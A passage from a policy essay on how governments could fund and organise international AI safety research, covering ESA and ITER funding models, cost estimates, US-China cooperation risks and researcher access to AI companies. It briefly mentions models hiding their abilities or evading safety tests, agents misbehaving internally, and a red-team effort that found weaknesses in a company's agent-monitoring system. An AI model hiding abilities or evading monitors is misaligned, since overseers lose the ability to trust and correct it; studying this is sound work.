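Contracts for more technologically interesting work get a higher weight, so that no country ends up with only construction and catering. A country that pays 10% of the budget and wins 9% of the weighted contracts has a coefficient of 0.9. The ideal is 1, but ESA gets every member to between 0.9 and 0.95 over five years, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”*.

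Suppose A, B and C adopt a minimum of 0.9 for their core budget of 100. On merit alone, A's laboratories would win 45, B's 25 and C's 30, because C has an excellent institute for testing AI. A's coefficient would be 0.75 (45/60) and B's 0.83 (25/30). To reach 0.9, A needs 54 and B 27, which leaves 19 for C. The programme would have to move 11 of its 100 away from the best proposals.

It could avoid some of this by choosing subjects in which A's laboratories are strong, but then the rule would change the agenda as well as the list of contractors. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because every grant might still go to the best applicant on its subject.

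The rule gives finance ministers a reason to contribute, and ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, says the agency's members strongly support it. But it can make projects slower and more expensive. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, argued in a report for the EU that the rule's rigid division of contracts had hurt efficiency and innovation in Europe's rocket industry.

ESA has responded with an approach it calls "fair contribution". Companies form whatever teams they like and compete first, and governments then adjust their contributions to match the results. ESA chose the European Launcher Challenge, a contest for new commercial rockets, to try this approach. The contest drew about €900 million in pledges, twice what ESA had expected. That is encouraging, but several governments had a national company on the shortlist and could guess where their money would go.

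The new approach has not removed national control. Britain left part of its money for the contest unallocated, and an ESA director said the agency could not spend it until Britain decided where it should go, according to Altagrove. A team that won money from an AI fund on merit could still wait months for its own government to pay.

Fair return would do the least damage to AI research that has to take place in many countries anyway. For example, researchers in Kenya are well placed to test whether a model's safeguards work in Swahili, and researchers in Finland to do the same in Finnish. Fair return would do much more harm to a project that needs one strong team.

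### Paying in parts

ITER goes further and lets members pay mostly in equipment. According to ITER, the EU is responsible for 45.6% of construction costs, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States for 9.1% each. Members deliver nine-tenths of this as finished components, systems or buildings. Each member has an agency with its own staff and budget that buys the parts from industry. Every member gets access to all the scientific results and intellectual property.

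To keep the shares fair, the project has its own currency, the ITER Unit of Account. A member earns a fixed credit for each part it supplies, whatever it pays for the part. This spares the members arguments about wages and exchange rates, but nobody can add up the bills to find the true total. An early estimate put Europe's contribution at €6.6 billion. In October 2025 the European Court of Auditors put it at €25.8 billion, €4.2 billion more than the previous estimate (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*). Some of the increase since the early estimate is presumably inflation.

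Members like this arrangement because their own companies learn to build fusion technology, but it makes the plan hard to change. China has signed 14 agreements covering all the equipment it is contributing, and has placed more than 93 design and manufacturing contracts, according to ITER (2025). If the scientists want a different design, they may have to renegotiate with a national agency and its suppliers, and adjust the credits.

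Membership is also hard to change. Russia still has a role in ITER despite EU sanctions, as Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports. Replacing a member that supplies equipment means finding someone else to make it as well as someone else to pay. Britain did leave because of Brexit, and ITER is honouring its existing contracts with British companies and institutes but not signing new ones.

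ITER is nine years behind the schedule it adopted in 2016, which was already years later than the original, but assembly has recently gone well. In July 2026 engineers installed the sixth of the nine modules that form the reactor's main chamber, almost six months ahead of the current schedule (World Nuclear News, *In pictures*, 2026). Europe finished making its last section of the chamber in October (World Nuclear News, *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026). Engineers installed the seventh module in November and expect to install the last two by mid-2027 (Voltgrid News, *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift*, 2026).

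With tolerances that small, a mistake by one country's supplier can delay the whole project. Nobody has built a reactor like this before, so it is hard to say how much of the delay comes from the way members pay, but having seven separate purchasing agencies can't have made the work easier.

An AI programme could accept computing time, data or staff instead of money. Hospital records that a country has already cleaned and anonymised would be useful because they are hard to buy. Computing time is riskier, because a government might offer whatever its supercomputer has to spare, and researchers would then choose experiments that fit the machine. The members would also have to agree on what an hour on an ageing chip was worth. EFAI, the planned European laboratory, will combine public computing time with private money, so it may face this problem early.

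### From £27 million to €31.5 billion

The sums under discussion for AI differ by a factor of about a thousand. The largest is the Centre for Future Generations' estimate of €30–35 billion over three years for a European institution that could compete in building advanced AI. Juijn and colleagues started with the computing power they thought the institution would need to match the leading companies by 2026, then added its other costs.

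| Item | Assumption | Cost (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips at about €65,000 each | 13 |
| Connections between chips | Mark-ups of 28% within racks and 15% between them | 5 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts | 6.5 |
| Staff | 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year | 4.5 |
| Energy | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour | 1.5 |
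| Maintenance and other operations | A lump sum | 1 |
| Total | | 31.5 |

Two of the costs don't quite match the stated assumptions. The two mark-ups come to about €5.6 billion, and 470 megawatts would cost about €0.9 billion over three years at the stated price, with the stated allowances for usage and cooling. The two differences roughly cancel, so the total barely changes. The larger uncertainty is the number of chips, which Juijn and colleagues based on companies' plans in 2024.

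€31.5 billion is about 40% more than ESA's record budget for the same length of time. If governments divided it using CERN's contribution scale, Germany would owe about €6.4 billion and Estonia about €53 million. The total would still be modest next to a leading company's spending. Petropoulos and colleagues cite Microsoft's plan to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone.

Fair return would be hard to apply here because about €13 billion would go to an American chip company, leaving members to compete only for the rest. Juijn and colleagues want the chips on no more than five campuses, because training slows down when chips are too far apart, so most members would be paying for data centres in other countries. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that the host countries could pay more, for example by financing their own infrastructure, roughly as Europe does as ITER's host.

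Petropoulos and colleagues would raise most of the institution's initial money from the EU, national governments and selected companies, and add income from licensing models, renting out spare computing power and private funding for particular programmes. The extra income would affect the agenda. A company might pay for a programme in return for part of the intellectual property, and licensing would reward work on models that customers want rather than, for example, a proof that a popular method is unsafe. Petropoulos and colleagues advise budgeting cautiously for this income because it is hard to predict. Cautious budgeting would also make it easier to turn down a lucrative programme that did little for the institution's mission.

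Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control and making them behave as intended. Its first partners included Canada's AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. In February 2026 the British government announced that OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, that the fund had reached £27 million, and that the first grants would go to 60 projects in eight countries.

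This is the closest thing so far to a pooled international fund for AI safety research, and it needed no treaty. It can pay for theory and for experiments on existing models, but £27 million would buy fewer than 500 of the superchips in the table. Some of its backers also build the systems that the researchers study. Such a fund needs reviewers who don't depend on the companies, and enough public money to continue if a company withdraws over an unwelcome result.

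### The cost of using AI to study AI

A research programme that trained no models would still have a large bill for using them. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices. If a public institute had 200 researchers who used as much on 220 working days a year, it would pay:

200 × 220 × $2,400 = $105.6 million a year

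That is $528,000 per researcher, close to the €500,000 a year that Juijn and colleagues budget for employing one. The Alignment Project's £27 million would cover this spending for about four months, and the €108 million for the pilot of RAISE, the EU's scheme for AI in science, would cover it for about a year. The estimate is rough. A public institute might negotiate a discount or use cheaper open models, and its researchers might need AI less than OpenAI's do. But a few very heavy users could push the average well above the median.

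The figure will also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell in less than 18 months from about 30 cents a question, in January 2025, to 0.04 cents.

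If that continued, the AI that costs the institute $106 million this year would cost about $8 million next year and $0.6 million the year after, for a total of about $114 million. A three-year contract at today's price would cost $317 million for the same AI. An institute should therefore buy access to models for no more than a year at a time.

The institute's bill may not fall 13-fold, though, because researchers who test the newest models have to pay for them, and others will find new uses for cheap ones. OpenAI's researchers still spend $2,400 a day after years of falling prices. But the institute could decide each year whether to keep the savings, run more tests or move to a better model.

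Staff and buildings, by contrast, need long-term funding. A scientist with a secure university job will hesitate to leave it for a programme funded for two years, and a long study of AI users needs the same team from start to finish. A data centre takes time to build and is useful for much longer than its chips, which last about four years according to Petropoulos and colleagues. They point to CERN, whose members, they say, commit to at least seven years of funding.

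Governments can make funding both stable and flexible by promising a total for several years without fixing what it will buy. ESA's core budget partly works this way, since its members agree on a sum for five years and review it after three. An AI programme could guarantee salaries and buildings for the whole period, order chips in batches and set the budget for model access at the start of each year. The members should also agree in advance who keeps the savings when prices fall, because finance ministries will want the money back and scientists will want to spend it on more tests.

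## What rival states could research together

The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, so an agenda that left either out would have little influence over many advanced systems. But even with a secure budget, they would be unlikely to study a problem together if either thought the other would gain more from the answer. Whether both could take part depends largely on the topic, because some kinds of safety research reveal far more than others about weapons, infrastructure or how to build a better model.

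### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks that a government runs when it works on AI safety with a rival.

Joint research could make AI more powerful everywhere, including in dangerous ways. This can happen through capability spillover, when research meant to make an AI system safer also makes it more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose the answers they prefer from a model and developers train it to give more answers like those. This can discourage harmful answers, but it also makes the model better at following instructions, and so more useful for almost anything. They add that a country might have reason to avoid some research of this sort even if it were working alone.

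Cooperation could also help a rival catch up. Suppose the leading country's best model scores 100 on some test of ability and the rival's scores 80. A joint discovery that adds 10 to both leaves the gap at 20. But if the leader already knew most of it and gains only 2, the gap shrinks to 12. A government whose priority is to stay ahead would accept equal gains, but one that fears powerful AI in anybody's hands would not.

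The partners might also have to reveal secrets that aren't about AI. To estimate how much damage hackers with AI could do to a country's power grid, for example, researchers need to know where the grid is weak. Finally, a partner could use the project to do harm, perhaps by hiding a back door in shared software or by using shared computers to develop something dangerous.

The usual checks on foreign partners don't cover these risks well. A university may have to look into a partner's military links and consult sanctions and export-control lists. Few of these procedures consider the specific features of a technology, so a project could pass them all and still produce a large capability spillover.

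### Why verification and protocols come out best

Bucknall and colleagues applied the four risks to four areas in which countries already cooperate or experts have urged them to.

| Area | More powerful AI everywhere | Rival catches up | Secrets exposed | Opening to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI systems and data centres) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
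| Protocols (agreed procedures and standards) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure (shared computers and research software) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations (tests of what a model can do) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

No area scores worse than moderate, and Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against cooperation on any of them.

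Verification suits joint research by rival states because the partners can decide in advance what they will learn. A verifier would only check a developer's claim to have trained a model on a particular dataset, whereas an evaluator might try to find out what data the developer used. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly over one another's territory, also limits what they can learn. Planes may carry only certified sensors with an agreed resolution, and the country to be overflown can inspect each plane before it takes off.

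If the United States and China agreed to report every training run above a certain size, their scientists could develop a meter that showed only whether a data centre's runs had stayed below that size. The meter would not help either country build a better model. But chip designers might have to explain how their hardware works, and inspectors might see how a data centre protects itself. One side could also hide a flaw in the meter that let it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the design and paying outsiders to find weaknesses, and they note that some proposed devices would work without details of the chips.

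Some verification research is riskier. Researchers who try to prove mathematically that a model meets a specification may discover properties that its developers didn't know about, and that knowledge could help make the model more powerful. Rival states would do better to start with methods for checking how much computing power a developer has used.

Work on protocols carries little risk because it mostly involves writing down what everyone already knows. The partners could agree, for instance, on what counts as an AI incident and who should be told about it. They could build on the safety frameworks that American developers have published and the voluntary safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in 2024. But this work would produce little new knowledge, so it would be a small part of a research budget and might belong with diplomats as much as with scientists.

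Governments can also use standards to help their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues say that Chinese organisations largely pushed through some international standards, and that China then used a world trade agreement that favours international standards to justify imposing them on foreign companies. They consider this an exception and think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

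### Why some tests are hard to share

To find out how much a model can do, evaluators look for ways to improve its performance. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers later built that instruction into their products. A rival who learned a new technique like this from a joint test could use it immediately. Anyone who wants a model to have a dangerous ability can also use a good test of that ability to measure their progress.

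Tests of whether a model could help with weapons or hacking are harder still to share, because the people who write them need expert knowledge of biology, chemistry or hacking that governments keep secret. In a joint test, the partner may also get privileged access to the model. These tests are therefore among the worst topics for rivals to study together, but they are also among those specialists most want to fund. In the expert survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers came second and tests of hacking ability came fifth.

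Other evaluation research is much easier to share. Chinese and American scientists could study how often models make false or biased claims, how well safeguards work in different languages, or whether a model did well on a test because it had seen the questions in training. Early experiments suggest that evaluators can run a test in a secure computing environment that keeps the questions private.

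The risk of sharing infrastructure varies just as much. Software for running tests, such as Britain's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot, reveals little about the country that wrote it. A shared computing cluster is riskier, because the chips that run safety experiments can also train dangerous models. Partners would be more likely to notice misuse on a shared machine than on a private one, but they would first have to trust one another enough to build it. A joint laboratory with its own data centre is therefore about the hardest form of cooperation for rivals to start with.

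The ratings are judgments, and none of the people who made them worked at a Chinese institution. A Chinese official might worry more about foreign inspectors and less about losing a lead. Bucknall and colleagues also set out to compare only the risks, so an area can rate well in their table without being worth much funding.

A state can also benefit from helping a rival. Rendall and colleagues argue that joint safety research would make it more likely that whoever first deploys a superintelligent system knows how to align it. If Chinese developers were about to release such a system, Americans would want them to have the best safety methods available. This is a strong reason to share safety methods that do little to advance capabilities, even between countries that agree on nothing else. But Rendall and colleagues warn that a race between the two countries would make such cooperation much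 harder.

### What scientists already share

Chinese and American researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries, according to figures that Bucknall and colleagues cite. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, and has remained so. Americans still write a large majority of their safety papers without foreign co-authors.

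This shows that the two countries' scientists can work together on safety, but it is weak evidence about the most sensitive topics. A joint paper on making image recognition more reliable carries few of the risks of a joint test for biological weapons. The yearly figures also leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so they can't show how more recent tensions have affected co-authorship.

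Companies have had joint projects too, with mixed results for anyone trying to keep a lead. Microsoft gained from the research laboratory it set up in China in 1998, but so did its future competitors. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI research around the world. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, a leading Chinese AI company.

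### Two precedents from the Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety while they had thousands of warheads aimed at each other.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. Their governments had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to check the size of an explosion. The experiment helped them agree on methods, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

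Scientists from rival countries jointly tested equipment for measuring nuclear explosions without learning how to build each other's bombs, which is a good precedent for research on verification. But their governments had already agreed to limit a single physical quantity, explosive yield, and relations between them were improving. The United States and China have no agreed limit on AI. They could still study ways to measure computing power, which is probably the closest equivalent to yield, but a developer can make a model more capable without using more computing power.

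The second example is the permissive action link, a device that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Early versions were also simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

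So a country can gain by giving a safety method to its rival. The links don't show that rivals can do research together, because the Americans had already designed them. They also don't show that a country would share something more complicated. A modern equivalent could be a list of topics to filter out of a model's training data. A safety method that worked only as part of a company's secret training process would be much harder to share, because the company might have to explain how it trains its models.

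### Talks and restrictions in 2026

Official contact on AI between the United States and China is recent. The two governments held a dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). In the same article, former American officials say the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China presumably hopes to learn similar things about the United States, and Bucknall and colleagues warn about this kind of exposure of secrets.

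In September, Chinese and American officials discussed AI for the first time as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xi then visited Washington for a summit that ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But the two governments said afterwards that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). According to the White House, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

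US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be close to the work on protocols that Bucknall and colleagues consider least risky, as long as it did not extend to the details of weapons tests. The two governments will also need research for the incident channel, because they will have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report.

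When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump would probably be no keener on a research agenda run by the United Nations, even though the UN's scientific panel makes no rules. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that military decisions using AI should always involve humans (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Direct talks between the two governments therefore look more promising than any plan that needs American support for a global body.

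Scientists and companies had gone further in July. Staff from Chinese and American AI companies contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, as did two researchers from a think tank under China's industry ministry. The text claims that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what is learned often serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". That is more optimistic than the ratings for evaluations justify. The text cites Bucknall and colleagues on this mutual interest, but Bucknall and four of his co-authors also worked on the Consensus, so the two documents are not independent evidence.

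Other events in the autumn made cooperation harder. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, of copying American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The companies allegedly used distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Evaluators also send a model many questions and record its answers, so an American company might struggle to tell a thorough Chinese test from an attempt to copy its model.

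Both governments also moved to tighten their controls on technology. In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). An American rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes chips and export controls as unresolved disputes. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new chip curbs will test the improvement in relations.

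These measures would affect some joint research much more than the rest. A shared computing cluster could need an American licence if Chinese companies were among its main users. But China's draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, so scientists who published their methods as they went would have fewer problems. Publication is also the best protection against hidden flaws in a verification tool.

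### An agenda for everyone or for allies

A government could respond to all this by working only with its allies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already works this way, without China. Allies can share secret knowledge about weapons more easily and worry less that a partner will use a joint test to catch up. But even allies do not always cooperate, as the temporary American block on Britain's early access to new models showed.

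A research agenda limited to allies works badly for verification. If the United States and its friends designed a meter for data centres, China would have good reason to suspect a hidden weakness and might refuse to install it. Bucknall and colleagues argue that countries are more likely to trust and use a method they helped to develop, and that such a method is also more likely to work with their equipment. Allies could do the early laboratory work alone, but they would risk having to repeat much of it once China joined.

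If an agenda were open to every country, any member could pass on what it learned, so the others would keep the most sensitive work out of it. The members might also spend their time on harmless topics simply because they could agree on them.

The European Space Agency's division between core and optional programmes suggests a way to combine the two. All countries could join and pay for a core of research that is safe to publish, and smaller groups of countries could pay for the rest. Based on the ratings by Bucknall and colleagues, the division might look like this.

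| Research | Who could take part | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A common definition of an AI incident | Everyone | It draws on knowledge that all sides have |
| Ways to check how much computing power a developer uses | Everyone, from the start | Rivals have to trust the results |
| Tests for false or biased answers in many languages | Everyone | They reveal no weapons knowledge and need local speakers |
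| Tests for biological weapons or hacking | Close allies | They rely on secret knowledge |
| Joint tests of unreleased models | Close allies | Evaluators could copy or tamper with a model |
| A shared computing cluster | Close allies for now | Members could use it for other purposes |

If the allied part grew much larger than the core, China might see it as an attempt to win a race and cut back its own cooperation. The allies could reduce this risk by publishing what they study and how much they spend, even if they kept the results secret. They could also invite China into a project once the project's scientists had found a way to do the work without exposing secrets, for example by running weapons tests inside a secure computing environment that all sides had checked.

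The core research could start without a treaty or a new institution. The new incident channel between the United States and China will not work well until both sides know when to use it. Trump and Xi, who are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, could ask a small group of Chinese and American scientists to review the past year's incidents, say which ones each government should have reported to the other, and publish the reasons.

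## Whether a public programme can keep up with the leading companies

Governments could agree on topics, members and a budget and still get results too late to use. Companies might also refuse to show a public programme's scientists the models and records they need. Both problems would be most serious for a programme meant to build better models than the companies do, and much less serious for a long study of AI users.

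### A hundredfold in two years

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It estimates how long each task in a large set, mostly software work, would take a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The longest horizons double about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. If that continued for the 24 months of a typical grant, they would grow by a factor of

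2^(24 / 3.6) ≈ 102

The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks. A hundred times that is 2,700 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's full-time work.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. The first three rows below use estimates from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
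| Since 2019 | 196 days | 13 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 300 times |
| November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | 102 times |

The horizons are also uncertain. As of January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026), found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a consistent error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

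Forecasting a year ahead isn't hopeless, though. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now a METR researcher, guessed that the longest time horizon of any AI model would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. The January forecast now looks quite good, although METR has changed its tasks since then.

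A hundredfold longer time horizon would not make research a hundred times easier. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much real work also requires AI to succeed more than half the time. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark trends with companies' own data on the tasks their agents complete 80% of the time. The trends overstated the length of those tasks 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google. Some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse than they are.

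Unlike many research questions, METR's main tasks also have answers that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A programme that wants better tests will still need people to invent them.

### Which questions go out of date

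METR's tests show how quickly this kind of work becomes outdated. In January METR more than doubled its set of long tasks. By March, Cotra considered the set nearly saturated, meaning that its results barely distinguished the best models, and in November METR reported results on harder tasks. Tests funded by a two-year grant could therefore be obsolete before the final report. Governments would do better to fund test-writing as a permanent service, with staff who add harder tasks every few months.

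Methods for testing AI models stay useful longer than the scores of any particular model. A way of detecting that a model is hiding its abilities might work on several generations of models, though researchers would have to try it again on each one. Progress in AI also doesn't shorten long-term studies of people. A health ministry that wants to know whether three years with an AI companion makes teenagers lonelier can't get the answer in six months, however much AI improves. The companions will change during the study, so the researchers would have to record which version each teenager used.

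Some work will become cheap if a programme waits. Software that would take engineers a year to write today might take an AI agent a few days near the end of a two-year grant. The programme could put off such work unless somebody needed it sooner, and spend the money first on studies that can't be sped up.

### Updates, stopping points and reserves

A programme could revise its agenda every year, stop projects that have lost their purpose, or reserve some money for new questions. Suppose a fund has €30 million for three years and starts ten projects that each cost €1 million a year. New models make three of them pointless by the end of the first year and two more by the end of the second. If nobody stops them, the fund will spend €3 million on pointless work in the second year and €5 million in the third.

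| Design | Spent on pointless work | Free for new questions | Available from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly update of the agenda only | €8 million | Nothing | Year four |
| Yearly stopping points | Nothing | €8 million | Year two |
| A reserve of one-fifth, no stopping points | €6.4 million | €6 million | The first day |
| A reserve and stopping points | Nothing | €12.4 million | The first day, in part |

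With the reserve, only eight of the ten projects could start. But no other design would let the programme respond if, say, a new model began to evade a widely used safety test three months in.

A yearly update cannot by itself redirect money the fund has already promised, but it can help decide how to use money that becomes free. Updating once a year may be too infrequent for some topics. At METR's rate, time horizons grow tenfold in twelve months, and the contributors to the Singapore Consensus took slightly longer than that to meet again and revise their list.

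The example assumes that reviewers can tell which projects have lost their purpose. In practice they may stop a slow project that would have succeeded, much as most ulcer researchers gave up on bacteria as a cause. Reviewers should therefore ask whether the question is still open and still matters, not whether the results so far are exciting. They would then stop a project to measure a skill that every new model has mastered, but might continue one that had spent a year on an unpopular theory of how models learn.

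A programme can also stop a project without dismissing its staff. If it guarantees salaries for several years, a team whose question has gone out of date can move to another question. Scientists would then have less reason to defend a pointless project, and good scientists would be more willing to join.

### What researchers need from the companies

A lot of safety research needs only a model that anyone can download. To test whether users could remove a model's safeguards, researchers have to retrain it, which they can do on their own computers. They can also do most research on how models work internally this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* estimates that downloadable models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability.

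At METR's rate, a model three months behind the leading one could handle tasks a little over half as long, and a model a year behind could handle tasks only a tenth as long. A downloadable model may therefore be a good substitute in one study and a poor one in another. The analyst Peter Wildeford, in a comment quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), points out that companies also have stronger models they haven't released. Downloadable models are further behind those.

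Other research needs a company's newest model. Testing a model's predecessor won't show whether the new one can break into a bank's computer systems. Evaluators need access before the release, preferably to a version without the usual safeguards, because a model may refuse to do something it is able to do. Companies sometimes allow early tests. METR lists evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September among its recent work.

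Even with access to the newest model, outsiders could not see how a company uses AI internally. They would need the company's records to learn how much AI is speeding up its research, or whether staff notice when an agent misbehaves. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about a report by Anthropic, gives examples of such evidence: the company's own tests of AI research ability, its monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff use its models. A public institute could not recreate this evidence, however large its budget.

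### What Anthropic let METR publish

Anthropic gave METR unusually good access to its records in 2026. METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks inside the company, doing the work of roughly 2.5 full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and saw data on computing power, headcount and AI use. METR, which took no payment, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

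Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the results, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company described these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say that they relied on evidence it couldn't show.

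Anthropic had a serious reason for the redactions. If METR had revealed the steps where AI sped up Anthropic's research most, competitors could have copied them, and the study would have made AI more powerful everywhere. But because of the redactions, other scientists can't check METR's reasoning or build on its data. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would have been especially useful to anyone planning a research programme, because bottlenecks could slow progress.

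Voluntary access did allow criticism. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. But a company that dislikes such a finding can choose another reviewer next time or decline to have one.

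Naam calls the redactions irresponsible. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for allowing the study at all, but supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company. A subpoena might inform American legislators without helping scientists in other countries. Chatham House mentions the aerospace industry, where companies must share information to meet safety requirements. Governments could impose a similar duty on AI companies that sell in their markets, and let inspectors read the records without publishing them. Two teams could examine the same evidence and publish their conclusions independently, which would give outsiders some protection against one team's mistakes. American companies would probably resist even this if the teams included people from a rival state.

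### Security, influence and distance

Access creates risks for the companies too. Chatham House reports a worry that a central institution would need to copy models to design tests for them, and that the copies could leak before anyone had tested them properly. Attackers have already targeted one evaluator, METR. In two security incidents in 2026, they stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

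Chatham House notes that research on how models work internally can often avoid this by using older models. Evaluators can also run many tests on a company's own computers, so that the weights never leave. This protects the model, but the company can watch the tests and could train its next model on the questions. A secure site that neither side fully controlled would be better for the most important tests.

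The companies could also dominate the institution, since they have more money, expertise and computing power than any public body. Chatham House suggests that a structure like CERN's, with many states sharing control, would help to prevent this. A company would then find it hard to take over by winning the support of one government. Shared control would do less to help an institute that depends on a company for early access, and so may hesitate to publish a damaging result even if nobody from the company sits on its council. The institute could reduce this pressure by publishing every refusal and the terms of every access agreement, and by doing enough of its work on downloadable models that it could continue if one company stopped cooperating.

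Chatham House, like Ho and colleagues, worries that a separate institution would draw safety researchers away from the companies. Outsiders would hear about discoveries late, and some scientists might not want to work so far behind the frontier. But visitors can find things that a company's own staff have missed. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and discovered several new weaknesses. A METR researcher had done much the same at Anthropic earlier in the year. A public programme could pay for regular visits like these and keep its permanent staff elsewhere, which would let it work closely with the companies and remain independent.

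Talent may be less of an obstacle than it seems, at least for evaluation. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, enough to plan large studies without owning a frontier model. Governments could easily match that sum, but they may not be able to offer the same freedom and pay, because public salary scales are often rigid.

### When AI does part of the research

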